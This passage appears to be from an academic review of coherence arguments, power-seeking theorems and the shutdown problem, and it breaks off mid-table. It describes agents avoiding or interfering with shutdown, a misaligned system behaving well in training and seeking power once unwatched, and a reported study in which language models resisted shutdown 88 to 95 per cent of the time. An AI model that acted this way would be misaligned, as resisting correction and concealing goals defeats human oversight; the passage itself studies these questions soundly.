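David would reject the contract in the second row. The randomised contract benefits both of them, because it leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged and replaces all the mushroom with pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a similar contract is available whenever a system prefers B to A and has a gap between C and each of them. A system with such gaps therefore has a reason to commit to more complete preferences until its preferences fit a utility function. They conclude that "non-dominated strategy implies utility maximization".

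They offer this as an intuitive argument and list several problems with it. The subagents ignore the future while trading but consider it when they sign the contract. The subagents also need to agree on how likely each offer is, and the argument does not yet cover pizzas that are useful mainly for trading later.

In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley objects that Wentworth and Lorell consider only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, a "myopic veto rule". Petersen makes a similar criticism. This seems right. Without a contract, John and David lose out because they judge each swap separately and refuse it if either objects. An agent that compared whole plans, including randomised ones, would see that refusing every swap is worse by both utility functions and discard that plan at the start.

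But such an agent might adopt the plan in the last row, and then it would always swap mushroom for anchovy. Anyone watching would think it preferred anchovy. The critics' best replies to Thornley build on this observation.

### Whether the gaps fill in over time

Under Thornley's rule, a person who has turned down the egg for the album will refuse the egg minus a dollar every time, as if they preferred the album. Each option they reject restricts their later choices. A commenter argues that an agent with a long enough history will behave as if its preferences were complete, whatever it stores internally. Thornley concedes that a sufficiently wide variety of past decisions would have this effect, but adds that it might take a very long time or never happen.

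Another commenter suggests that an agent with transitive but incomplete preferences behaves as if it picked a utility function at random before its first choice and maximised that function from then on. Thornley finds this plausible. The suggestion also fits the mathematics of incomplete preferences, which uses a set of utility functions instead of a single one. Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences* removes completeness from a standard set of axioms for beliefs and preferences, and obtains a convex set of expected utilities. If the suggestion is right, someone who watched the agent only once might be unable to tell it from an expected-utility maximiser.

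Petersen calls this worry trammelling and replies in two ways, depending on whether the agent foresees its options. If it does, it chooses a plan at the start, and several plans may be equally acceptable. Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have chosen the water.

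Unforeseen options can remove some of this freedom. Suppose the agent gives up A for B and only then learns that it can swap B for A−. It now has to keep B, although it has no preference between B and A−. Petersen proves that this loss of freedom is limited when the agent's options fall into separate classes, with every option comparable to the others in its class and to none outside it. If the classes are apples and bananas of various qualities, the agent may lose its freedom to choose a bad apple over a good banana, but it can always choose freely between the best apple and the best banana.

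In a comment on Petersen's post, Wentworth answers that this defines the problem away. He argues that behaviour is what matters for controlling an AI, and that an agent that chooses one plan at the start and then acts as if it had complete preferences has immediately filled the gaps in its preferences. Another commenter adds that the agent will reliably accept an option it doesn't prefer to its current one if that leads to something better. If it can swap the egg for the album and then the album for A+, it has to accept the album, even though it has no preference between the album and the egg.

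Petersen replies that no complete ranking would predict the agent's choices in general. Offered A+ or B, the agent may take either. A model with complete preferences would have to rank the two as equal, so it would predict that the agent always chooses B+ (a slightly improved B) over A+, when the agent may still choose A+.

Both descriptions seem right, but for different predictions. Wentworth's suits an agent that has already chosen its plan, while Petersen's is needed to predict which plan the agent will choose, or what a fresh copy would do with the same offers. Designers who want to use preferential gaps as a safety feature need to know which of these situations their system will be in.

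Another, more direct reply to Thornley is that a capable agent would not have important gaps in its preferences. One commenter expects an advanced AI that has to choose between the egg and the album to work out which it values more, since thinking takes few resources and the choices that concern safety researchers have high stakes. Another asks for one sensible example of a highly intelligent and economically useful system with incomplete preferences. A third points out that remembering rejected options uses resources that the agent could use for something else.

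Participants in the same discussion suggested some reasons a system might have gaps in its preferences. Ranking everything might take too much computation. The system might learn to imitate people, whose preferences have gaps. Developers might also train it to take a default action whenever it recognises that a situation is unfamiliar. These examples show how a useful system could have gaps, but nobody in the discussion showed that gaps are likely.

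### The money pump for independence

Money pumps for independence raise a similar question about whether earlier plans should influence later choices. The invented agent with the popular preferences in Allais's problem illustrates this question. It gives extra weight to bad draws when it scores a lottery. The safe lottery pays $2,400 on all hundred tickets, and the agent scores it at 2,400. The risky lottery pays $2,400 on tickets 35–100, $2,500 on tickets 2–34 and nothing on ticket 1, and the agent scores it at 2,395.

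The agent prefers the safe lottery before the draw. If it then learns that its ticket is between 1 and 34, the risky lottery becomes a 33 in 34 chance of $2,500. This scores 2,405, so the agent now prefers it to a sure $2,400. An agent that satisfied independence could not change its mind in this way, because the two lotteries pay the same on the tickets it has just ruled out.

A trader can exploit the change. The agent starts with the risky lottery and pays a dollar to exchange it for the safe one. If its ticket turns out to be between 1 and 34, it pays another dollar to change back. It ends up with the same prize as if it had kept the risky lottery, minus one or two dollars, whatever its ticket.

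Backward induction prevents this loss, because the agent foresees that it would change back, so it does not pay the first dollar. But the trader can exploit this foresight. Suppose the agent starts with the safe lottery and may exchange it for the risky one, free of charge, if its ticket is between 1 and 34. It predicts that it will make the exchange, so it values its position at only $2,395. It will pay a dollar in advance to cancel the right to exchange, which leaves it with a sure $2,399, although it could have had $2,400 by not using that right.

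| How the agent chooses | Pays to exchange, then to change back | Can pay to cancel a free exchange |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | Risky lottery minus $1 or $2: a sure loss | Risky lottery |
| Backward induction | Risky lottery | Safe lottery minus $1: a sure loss |
| Makes the best plan and keeps to it | Safe lottery minus $1 | Safe lottery |

The agent in the last row, called resolute, avoids a sure loss in both cases. In the middle column it pays a dollar for something it prefers to the risky lottery, and it cannot get the safe lottery for free. According to Petersen, the philosopher Edward McClennen introduced resolute choice, and AI safety researchers often discuss a version of it as "updatelessness".

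Resoluteness demands more than Thornley's rule because it can require an agent to act against its preferences. A person who follows Thornley's rule by keeping the album and refusing the egg minus a dollar never does this. A resolute agent, however, keeps the safe lottery even after learning that its ticket is between 1 and 34, when it would prefer the risky one. Gustafsson argues against this way of escaping money pumps, and an agent that reconsidered its plan after learning about its ticket would abandon it.

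On the other hand, agents may need to keep to their plans for reasons unrelated to lotteries. In Parfit's hitchhiker case, a driver will rescue someone stranded in the desert only if the driver predicts that they will pay once they reach town. Once in town, the hitchhiker would rather keep the money. If the driver predicts accurately, only hitchhikers who would keep to a plan to pay are rescued.

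The pump therefore shows that an agent must satisfy independence, stick to plans it no longer likes, or risk a sure loss. It also assumes the agent can rank all the lotteries. Thornley points out that Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all take completeness as a premise, so they do not directly apply to agents with incomplete preferences.

### Exploitation in practice

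Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, suspects that the money pump for completeness works as a way to model AI behaviour, but still rejects the coherence argument, partly because nobody has found a true money pump for continuity. An agent that violates continuity may pay a penny to avoid a 1 per cent chance of disaster, and also pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance. The agent gets a lower risk for its penny, even though the payment may look excessive.

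Bales's broader objection is that being exploitable is harmless if nobody exploits you. To trade an AI into a sure loss, someone would have to know about the flaw in its preferences, want to exploit it and have the right goods to trade. Satisfying the axioms also offers little protection, because people usually take advantage of each other by other means, such as lies, threats and better information. An AI with coherent preferences can still lose its money to someone who understands the stock market better.

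Removing every flaw would also have costs:

- **Effort.** Developers could spend the same effort on teaching the system about finance, which might save it more money.
- **Computation.** Maximising expected utility exactly is intractable if the agent distinguishes enough possible states of the world. Approximations are cheaper, but they still use resources.
- **Conflict with present preferences.** Suppose an AI that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A builds a successor without the circle, which prefers A to C. The successor will pay to exchange C for A, and its maker will regard this as paying to make things worse.

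Bales observes that successful institutions tolerate such flaws. On a company board that decides by majority vote, Alice and Bob may prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol may prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice may prefer Z to X. The board then has circular preferences even though no member does. Many firms keep majority voting despite strong competition, presumably because the flaw does them little harm or the voting system has other benefits.

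The comparison has limits. A company can't easily inspect and rewrite the way it makes decisions, whereas Omohundro expected an AI to do so. Bales also acknowledges that an agent can lose out without any trader if it happens to face the wrong series of choices, and that one AI might exploit another more easily if it could read the other's source code.

Bales makes the weaker claim that optimisation will push AI systems towards expected-utility maximisation, especially in situations they often meet or where exploitation is a real danger. This is close to Grace's view that incoherence creates pressure to reform. Bales's claim would not justify treating an AI as an exact maximiser in a situation it has never met and its developers never tested, such as a first real opportunity to escape human control.

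### What would settle the dispute

A new theorem could still help the coherence argument, but it would have to define capability without mentioning completeness and then prove that every capable agent has complete preferences. Petersen's results imply that avoiding sure losses and missed gains is too weak a definition.

Researchers would also have to agree on what counts as a loss when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide which of two closed boxes will contain the egg and which the album, then adds a dollar to the left box. The left box now offers an even chance of the egg plus a dollar or the album plus a dollar, while the right box offers an even chance of the egg or the album alone. But however the coin landed, one box contains the egg and the other the album, and the person has no preference between these even when one comes with a dollar. *Stochastic Dominance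 for Incomplete Preferences* defends the view that rationality requires preferring the left box. An agent with a set of utility functions would choose it, because its average utility is higher under every function in the set.

Whether real systems have lasting gaps is an empirical question. Economists already test for them in human choices. *Identification of Incomplete Preferences* (Beresteanu and Rigotti, 2025) shows that data on a whole population's choices can be enough to reject the hypothesis that everyone has complete preferences, and applies its methods to the 2018 midterm elections in Ohio.

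AI systems should be easier to study, because a researcher can give many identical copies different offers. A system with a gap would almost always choose A+ over A, but would sometimes choose B over either. A system that chose at random among similar options would also sometimes choose A over A+.

The researcher could then offer to trade A− for B with two groups of copies, one that had turned down A to get B and one that had never been offered A. If only the first group always refused, the system would be avoiding the money pump while keeping its gaps, in the way Thornley describes. If both groups sometimes accepted, the money pump would work on it. The researcher could repeat the test as training continued to see whether the gaps closed, and whether they did so only for the kinds of trade on which the system had been losing.

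## Whether power-seeking results hold for agents that do not optimise

If capable agents need not maximise expected utility, a proof that expected-utility maximisers seek power may not apply to them. The best-known proofs make the even stronger assumption that the agent follows an exactly optimal policy in a Markov decision process. Later work gets similar results from much weaker assumptions about rationality. However, most of these proofs treat a very wide range of goals as equally likely, and critics now mostly object to that premise.

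### Power as average achievable value

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, measure the power of a state by how much reward an agent could get from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)].

Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can expect if it starts there. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, a number below 1. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward the agent gets for already being in s, and the fraction converts the total into an average per step.

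Suppose a robot can shut itself down or enter a room on the left or right. Each room has two places. The robot can stay in either place on the right, but on the left it can stay in only one and must leave the other as soon as it arrives. The table gives the power of each position if every reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.9.

| Position | What the robot can do next | Power |
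|---|---|---|
| Shut down | Nothing | 0.50 |
| Left room | Stay in one place, or visit the other every second step | 0.59 |
| Right room | Stay in whichever place it prefers | 0.67 |

A single random reward averages 1/2, and the better of two averages 2/3.

These figures depend on the assumed distribution of rewards. If we knew that the robot was rewarded only for being shut down, shutdown would have the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore look for a claim that holds whatever the initial distribution. They take a reward function and consider all its permutations, which are the ways of reassigning the same rewards to different states.

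If a reward function makes it optimal for the robot to go left, swapping the rewards of the left room's states with those of the matching states on the right makes it optimal to go right, because the robot can do everything there that it could do on the left. The swap turns different functions that favour the left into different functions that favour the right, so at least as many permutations favour the right as the left. The argument doesn't work in reverse, because staying in the second place on the right has no equivalent on the left.

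This requires one set of options to contain an exact copy of another, which is rare in complicated environments. Turner and colleagues need less symmetry if the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, because then only the states where it ends up matter. Shutdown is one such state, and an agent that stays on can usually reach many others. In Pac-Man, where the player avoids ghosts in a maze, an immediate death leads to a single final screen, while surviving keeps thousands of other endings possible. For any reward function, most of its permutations make it optimal to survive for now.

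Turner and colleagues prove that the option with more power can be optimal less often, so the link between power and optimality is not true by definition. Suppose an agent could stay for good in any of three places. The road north leads to the first place and then on to the other two, while the road north-east leads straight to the other two. Going north gives the agent more power, 3/4 against 2/3, because it can still reach all three. But north is optimal only when the first place is the best, which happens a third of the time, because it is a detour on the way to the other two.

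Power also depends on which actions the agent can discover. In another example, one route leads to three outcomes, but two of them each require one specific action out of an astronomical number. An optimal agent has more power on that route than on a route with two easily reached outcomes, but a real agent that has not discovered the special actions has less.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that some permutations are more likely than others because designers try to specify good reward functions.

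### Dropping optimality

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that power-seeking results can hold for agents that are not optimal. The paper simplifies Pac-Man to three outcomes. If the player goes left, a ghost kills it. If the player goes right, it can reach a cherry or an apple.

These outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. A maximiser picks the outcome with the highest utility, and a minimiser picks the lowest. A satisficer picks at random among the outcomes that are good enough, here those with a utility of at least 3. The table shows the probability that each agent ends up with fruit.

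| Ghost | Apple | Cherry | Maximiser | Satisficer | Minimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average** | | | **2/3** | **2/3** | **2/3** |

A Boltzmann-rational agent also averages two thirds, and so does an agent that ignores the utilities and picks an outcome at random. If a rule picks the outcome worth 10 with probability a, the one worth 5 with probability b and the one worth 0 with probability c, then a + b + c = 1. The ghost has each utility in two of the six orders, so the rule picks it with an average probability of (a + b + c)/3, or one third, and picks one of the other two outcomes the remaining two thirds of the time. The same calculation works for any rule that considers only the utilities and not which outcome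 has them. The two-thirds average therefore reflects the number of outcomes on each side and does not depend on how rational the agent is.

The averages do not show how the rules differ across individual orders. The maximiser and the minimiser each favour the fruit in four orders and the ghost in two. The satisficer favours the fruit in two orders and is evenly split in the other four. Turner and Tadepalli write in the caption to their version of the table that two thirds of the orders strictly favour the fruit under every rule, but this is wrong for the satisficer. Their theorem still holds in this case, because the satisficer never favours the ghost.

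The theorem applies to retargetable decision rules. A rule is retargetable from A to B if a fixed permutation of its parameters makes it favour B whenever it used to favour A. If n different permutations do this, and no two of them ever lead to the same parameters, then at least n times as many parameter settings favour B as favour A. In the Pac-Man case n is 2, because one can swap the ghost's utility with the apple's or with the cherry's. The theorem does not apply to a rule that always chooses the ghost, because that rule is not retargetable.

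Turner and Tadepalli prove that a rule is retargetable in this way if it depends only on the options' expected utilities and if the larger set of options contains n copies of the smaller. This result covers all the agents above, as well as an agent that examines a few options at random and takes the best of them.

The proof doesn't seem to require any of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. It relies on the fact that relabelling the outcomes relabels the choice in the same way. This is also true of an agent that violates independence by giving extra weight to bad draws, and of an agent with preferential gaps that picks at random among options it can't rank.

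The theorem assumes some competence, since the random agent selects a final outcome at random and then reaches it. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination rather than turning the steering wheel at random. A Pac-Man player that instead tossed a coin at the first junction would meet the ghost half the time rather than a third of the time.

The prediction also depends on what the parameters describe. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player has five first moves. Suppose the player will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If the parameters are rewards for the first move, most permutations favour one of the other four moves, and the player dies. If they are rewards for where the player ends up, most permutations favour the ladder. Shah's twitching robot, whose preferences concern only how it acts, is an extreme case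 of an agent rewarded for its moves. Turner and Tadepalli consider such agents less worrying, but also less useful.

A training method can be retargeted only towards behaviour it can discover. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, does not learn to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so changing the rewards in the other rooms does not affect what it learns. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will be more retargetable and will therefore produce more agents that seek power.

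### How much a maximiser takes

Retargetability helps to predict which outcomes an agent will aim for, but not how much it will take from others in pursuing them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares address this by dividing the universe into regions, each with its own state and resources. The agent's utility is the sum of its utilities for the regions' final states. Suppose the agent does not care about one region, gathering resources there yields at least as many resources as it uses, and those resources would allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could achieve without them. Then every optimal plan takes resources from that region.

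They illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits. Burning a bit destroys it and yields one unit of energy, and flipping a bit uses one unit. People live in a region of four bits that the agent doesn't care about. The agent gets a point for each 1 in its own region, which starts as four zeros. Using only its own region, it can burn two zeros and flip the other two, for a score of 2. If it burns the people's four bits instead, it can flip all four of its own zeros and score 4, so a maximiser burns the people's bits.

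The agent would still take resources from the people's region if it cared only a little about that region. The extra resources are worth 2 points to the agent, so it takes some whenever the region's best and worst states differ by less than 2 points.

This result depends on maximisation in a way that the Pac-Man result doesn't. A satisficer that accepts a score of 2 can leave the people's bits alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect a system that only approximates maximisation to take the same resources if it can work out how. That is plausible for a system that keeps looking for improvements, but not for one that stops when its result is good enough. However, Benson-Tilsen and Soares warn that a satisficer might reach its target by building a powerful maximiser.

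### Power in decision trees

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney models an agent's decisions as a tree of choices and chance events rather than as a Markov decision process. Each path through the tree ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. At each point, the agent can choose from a set of lotteries over these outcomes, one for each strategy it could follow from there. It has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

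Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility but tries to assume nothing about its goals. The agent's utility function is drawn at random from a distribution that meets three conditions. Every permutation of a utility function is as likely as the original, no range of utility functions is impossible, and the agent is almost certain to prefer some outcomes to others. Unlike Gallow's model, this allows the values of different outcomes to be correlated, though every pair must be correlated to the same degree.

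A type of power can be a convergent goal to three degrees. It is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the position with more power as the one with less. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the position with more power, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. Tarsney proves a result for each of four ways to compare two positions.

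| Position I has more power than position J if | Highest grade of convergence |
|---|---|
| I offers every lottery that J offers, and others too | Strict |
| I extends J's range of lotteries in every direction | Absolute |
| I offers every lottery that J offers, and others too, once the outcomes in J are relabelled | Weak |
| I extends J's range in every direction, once the outcomes in J are relabelled | Strict |

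For the first row, suppose position I lets the agent choose between outcomes x and y, while position J leads only to x. Ignoring exact ties, half of all random agents prefer y and go to I. The other half prefer x, which they can get from either position, so they choose between I and J with equal probability. In total, 75 per cent of agents go to I.

For the second row, suppose J gives three outcomes an equal chance, while I lets the agent raise the chance of any one of them to a half, leaving the others at a quarter each. Every agent with a favourite outcome chooses I. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power can have a similar effect, because they make an agent more likely to succeed at whatever it attempts.

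The third row has only the weak grade because extra options in one direction may not lead more agents to choose it. Suppose going up gives outcomes x, y and z with chances (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while going down lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Going down offers more lotteries, including the one for going up with x and y swapped. But an agent goes up if it prefers x to y and down if it prefers y to x, so half of all agents go each way.

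### Why power does not rank every option

Many real choices open some possibilities and close others, so none of these four comparisons applies to them. Tarsney proves that no measure can both rank every pair of positions and predict the choices of random agents in all cases.

The proof compares two positions. In one, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the rest equally likely. In the other, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. The table gives the expected utility of each position when there are ten outcomes.

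| Position | An agent that values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | An agent that values one outcome at 1 and nine at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Boost one outcome | 0.92 | 0.25 |

An easily pleased agent wants protection from the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the best outcome. Tarsney's three conditions permit a random draw of agents that nearly always produces the first type, and another that nearly always produces the second. The ranking therefore makes the wrong prediction for one of these draws, whichever position it puts first.

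An agent's behaviour is easier to predict if it can get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Both agents in the table value absolute power at 1, the highest possible value. The expected utility of a position changes smoothly with the lotteries it offers, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive.

How much an agent will risk for absolute power still depends on its goals. If the alternative is to boost one outcome, the hard-to-please agent will accept up to a 75 per cent chance of an outcome worth 0 in exchange for a chance of absolute power, while the easy-to-please agent will accept only about 8 per cent. Tarsney also expects the theory to predict little in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful cannot hope for anything like absolute power and seeking more power usually has significant downsides.

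### Which steps need expected utility

Tarsney calls expected-utility maximisation a substantive assumption and is sceptical of the coherence argument for it. Some of the proofs could do without it.

The result about extending a range in every direction needs the weakest rationality assumptions. Its proof takes the best lottery in the smaller range and moves a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. The new lottery is still within the larger range, and the agent prefers it. An agent that violates independence by giving extra weight to bad draws would prefer it too. So would an agent with preferential gaps, if it ranks at least one outcome above another. If such agents compare whole plans and keep to the one they choose, they will go to the position with the larger range.

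Agents that don't keep to their plans may avoid extra options. Using backward induction, the agent from Allais's problem paid a dollar to cancel its right to a free exchange, although keeping that right would have given it every lottery it had before and one more. It therefore preferred less power, as defined in the first row of Tarsney's table. An expected-utility maximiser never does this, because it later makes the choices it now wants itself to make.

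Tarsney uses a geometrical theorem about expected utilities to show that some agents strictly prefer the position with more lotteries. This step would still work if only a few of the possible agents were expected-utility maximisers, as long as the others were not averse to extra options. The proof for the fourth row is harder to adapt because it gradually blends two utility functions until the agent is indifferent between two sets of lotteries. Covering agents that have no utility function would require a different argument.

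The claim about nearly absolute power relies on the continuity axiom. An agent that puts safety before everything else might turn down the power to bring about any outcome with 99.9 per cent certainty, if the remaining 0.1 per cent included an unsafe outcome that it could otherwise avoid.

### Goals that an agent learns in training

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers only the goals that fit an agent's training, since developers do not draw goals at random from all possible goals. A goal fits if it is a reward function that makes the agent's behaviour in training optimal. In the paper's example, an agent learns to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin is always at the end. The goals of reaching the coin and reaching the end both fit this training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran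 to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put a trained agent in a new situation from which it cannot return to any state it saw in training. It can shut down or move on to other new states. Its training does not constrain the rewards of these states, so swapping their rewards produces another goal that fits the training equally well.

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the agent can stay in a certain room indefinitely. A reward of 0.5 per step in the room adds up to 5. If the agent receives a one-time reward of 8 for shutting down, it shuts down. Swapping the two rewards makes the room worth 80 and shutdown 0.5, so the agent stays on. With nine such rooms there are nine swaps, so at least nine times as many goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown as to accept it. In general, if there are n states that the agent can keep returning to, and γ is high enough, the share of goals that lead it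 to avoid shutdown is n/(n + 1).

This narrows the assumption about goals but reintroduces a strong one about rationality, namely that the agent pursues its learned goal optimally in a situation it has never seen. Krakovna and Kramar list other simplifications, including that training is equally likely to produce any goal consistent with it and that no reward is negative.

The condition on negative rewards matters because exchanging two negative rewards can leave the agent's choice unchanged. Suppose the shutdown state has a reward of −0.8 and the room has a reward of −0.5 per step. Staying in the room gives a total reward of −5, so the agent shuts down. After the exchange, staying gives −8 and shutting down gives −0.5, so the agent still shuts down.

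### From useful to catastrophic

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that results like these fall well short of showing that AI will disempower humanity. Even if power is useful for most goals, most intelligent agents may not pursue it, because agents usually have several goals. Thorstad would find more money useful but would not rob a bank, even with no chance of getting caught, because of other values such as fairness. Agents may also pursue power without seeking so much that humanity permanently loses control, just as most people want some money but very few want to rule the world.

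Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve goals. Power in this sense is useful to an agent that wants to save the whales or to one that wants to help humanity. They conjecture that optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but their theorems don't prove it. Tarsney similarly notes that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any topping another suggested, each has absolute power over the topping.

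Thorstad's distinctions seem right, and the toy universe of bits shows the assumptions needed to get from one claim to the next. In that universe, the agent strips the people's region because it maximises and because of two premises about its goals: it has a use for every extra unit of energy, and it cares too little about what happens to the people.

Tarsney's partial reply is that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be alarming, so it isn't necessary to show that nearly all agents would. But that figure would have to be the probability that the agent would seek power in a way that greatly harms people, and none of these theorems gives that probability.

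### Counting goals

Thorstad also objects to counting permutations. If an agent can end up in one shutdown state or nine alternatives, all ten equally likely to be the best, it shuts down 10 per cent of the time. If the shutdown state is replaced with Dreamland, a network of 81 states that the agent can move between freely but never leave, the agent goes there 90 per cent of the time. Inside Dreamland, it does something harmless, such as counting sheep.

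If this prediction is correct, the shutdown problem has an easy solution. One could reject the prediction because a sensible agent would see that counting sheep in one state is much like counting them in another, but that means giving up the assumption that made shutdown look unlikely.

The better response is to reject the prediction and rely on an argument that doesn't relabel outcomes. If an agent can enter Dreamland at any time, staying outside gives it every lottery Dreamland offers and more. Tarsney's first comparison therefore favours staying outside, however large Dreamland is. Another option is the means–ends argument, on which a robot that wants to deliver coffee avoids Dreamland because it has no coffee to deliver there. That argument requires a premise about what the robot wants, but it doesn't involve counting anything.

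Thorstad's more basic complaint is that we learn little about an agent from permutations of its values. Someone may value helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers produces a robber, but it doesn't follow that this person could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more permutations that favour crime, but doesn't make crime much more likely.

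Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, challenges Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that all the goals that fit an agent's training are equally likely. An agent that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes may never have come across an unattended albino snake. On their assumption, its training makes it no less likely to steal one. Real systems learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases. Thorstad concludes that an agent could learn to honour shutdown requests in the same way.

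This is a strong objection to equal weighting, although Krakovna and Kramar present it as a simplification and invite others to relax it. Suppose nine goals lead to avoiding shutdown for every one that leads to accepting it. If training makes each accepting goal nine times as likely as each avoiding goal, the agent accepts shutdown half the time. If it makes them 81 times as likely, the agent accepts 90 per cent of the time. How much the count matters therefore depends on how well training generalises.

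Defenders of the power-seeking argument can instead argue that training may favour dangerous goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), by Richard Ngo and colleagues, argues that a system with a broad, misaligned goal would behave well while it expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. This would earn it high rewards, which would strengthen the misaligned goal. Once it noticed that training was over, it would seek power more directly. If this is right, good behaviour in training is weak evidence of a safe goal, which undermines much of Thorstad's point about generalisation. But the argument assumes that the system already has such a goal and understands that it is in training.

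In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith likewise expects systems that plan strategically towards problematic objectives to seek power by default. But he allows that training this tendency away across a wide enough range of situations might not be very hard for developers who actively tried.

### Testing the predictions

An experiment could test how much agents' shutdown behaviour depends on the number of options they have and how much on their training. Researchers would train many agents on the same tasks from different random starting points, then let each choose between shutting down and entering unfamiliar rooms. If counting options predicts behaviour well, the share of agents that avoid shutdown should rise from about 50 per cent with one room to 90 per cent with nine, and fall again when the researchers put a Dreamland behind the shutdown door. If Thorstad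 is right, the number of rooms should matter much less than whether the agents had learned to honour similar requests.

Thorstad describes a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues that gives some idea of how much instructions can matter. Thirteen language models solved a series of maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the user also told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. The models could reach the same outcomes with or without this instruction, so counting outcomes would not have predicted the change or the difference between models.

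No significant harm was at stake in that study, so it does little to test the claim about catastrophe. To test it, researchers would have to vary how much an agent would gain from more power, how likely the attempt is to fail and how much other people would lose. An agent that takes spare computing power when nobody else needs it, but not when taking it would interrupt someone's work, seeks power but not regardless of the harm to others. Researchers would also need to repeat the test when the agent has no reason to think anyone is watching, because the kind of agent Ngo and colleagues describe would pass the ordinary version.

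## Which rationality axioms the shutdown theorems need

The power-seeking theorems estimate how many possible agents would avoid shutdown. Research on the shutdown problem instead examines which features of an individual agent's preferences would make it interfere with its off switch. This makes it easier to see what each axiom contributes and which one a designer might give up.

### The 2015 attempt

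Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it, even though rational agents have incentives to resist by default. They looked for a utility function that would make an agent shut down safely when someone pressed a button, give it no incentive to prevent or cause the press, and make it pass the same behaviour on to any subsystem it built.

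Suppose an agent assigns a utility of 10 to staying on and 4 to being shut down, and there is a 0.5 chance that someone will press the shutdown button. If the agent leaves the button alone, its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. If it can interfere and cut the chance of a press to 0.1, its expected utility rises to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4, so it interferes. If the utility of shutdown is 12 instead, the agent gains by getting someone to press the button.

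An obvious remedy is to make the two utilities equal. In the example above, a bonus of 6 points for shutdown would make the agent indifferent. If continuing to run were later worth 15 points, the bonus would have to rise to 11. Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010) describes a hypothetical guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A very intelligent AI would try to take control of the detonator or the guard, unless it was indifferent to the explosion. Arbital's *Utility indifference* adds the aim that the AI should want to keep the switch working even if it can rewrite itself.

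The method fails to meet that further aim. With the bonus, the agent's expected utility is 10 whether the chance of shutdown is 0.1 or 0.99, so it acts as if it were certain nobody will press the button. It will start a ten-year project even when it probably has a day left to run, and it has no reason to repair the button if a wire comes loose. Soares and his co-authors found no utility function that met all their conditions. MIRI, the institute where three of them worked, called the problem "wide-open" in a 2014 announcement, *New paper*.

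*Human Control* (2023) models the agent's decision to obey a shutdown instruction separately from whether the system and all its subagents have actually stopped, because an agent could switch itself off and leave a copy running elsewhere.

### What each condition contributes

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems that apply to a wider class of agents than expected-utility maximisers. The aim is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

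In the First Theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Its action affects only the probability of a press. An agent that meets six conditions will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers to keep running, and to cause one if it prefers to be shut down. The Second Theorem suggests that useful agents will often have one of these preferences, and the Third Theorem suggests that they will make sacrifices to act on it.

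| Condition | Theorem | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| **Option set independence.** A preference between two lotteries does not depend on what else is on offer. | All three | We can speak of the agent's preference between running on and shutdown without listing its other options |
| **Transitivity** | All three | Joins separate preferences together |
| **Backward induction** | First | The agent sees that its action changes what is likely to happen next |
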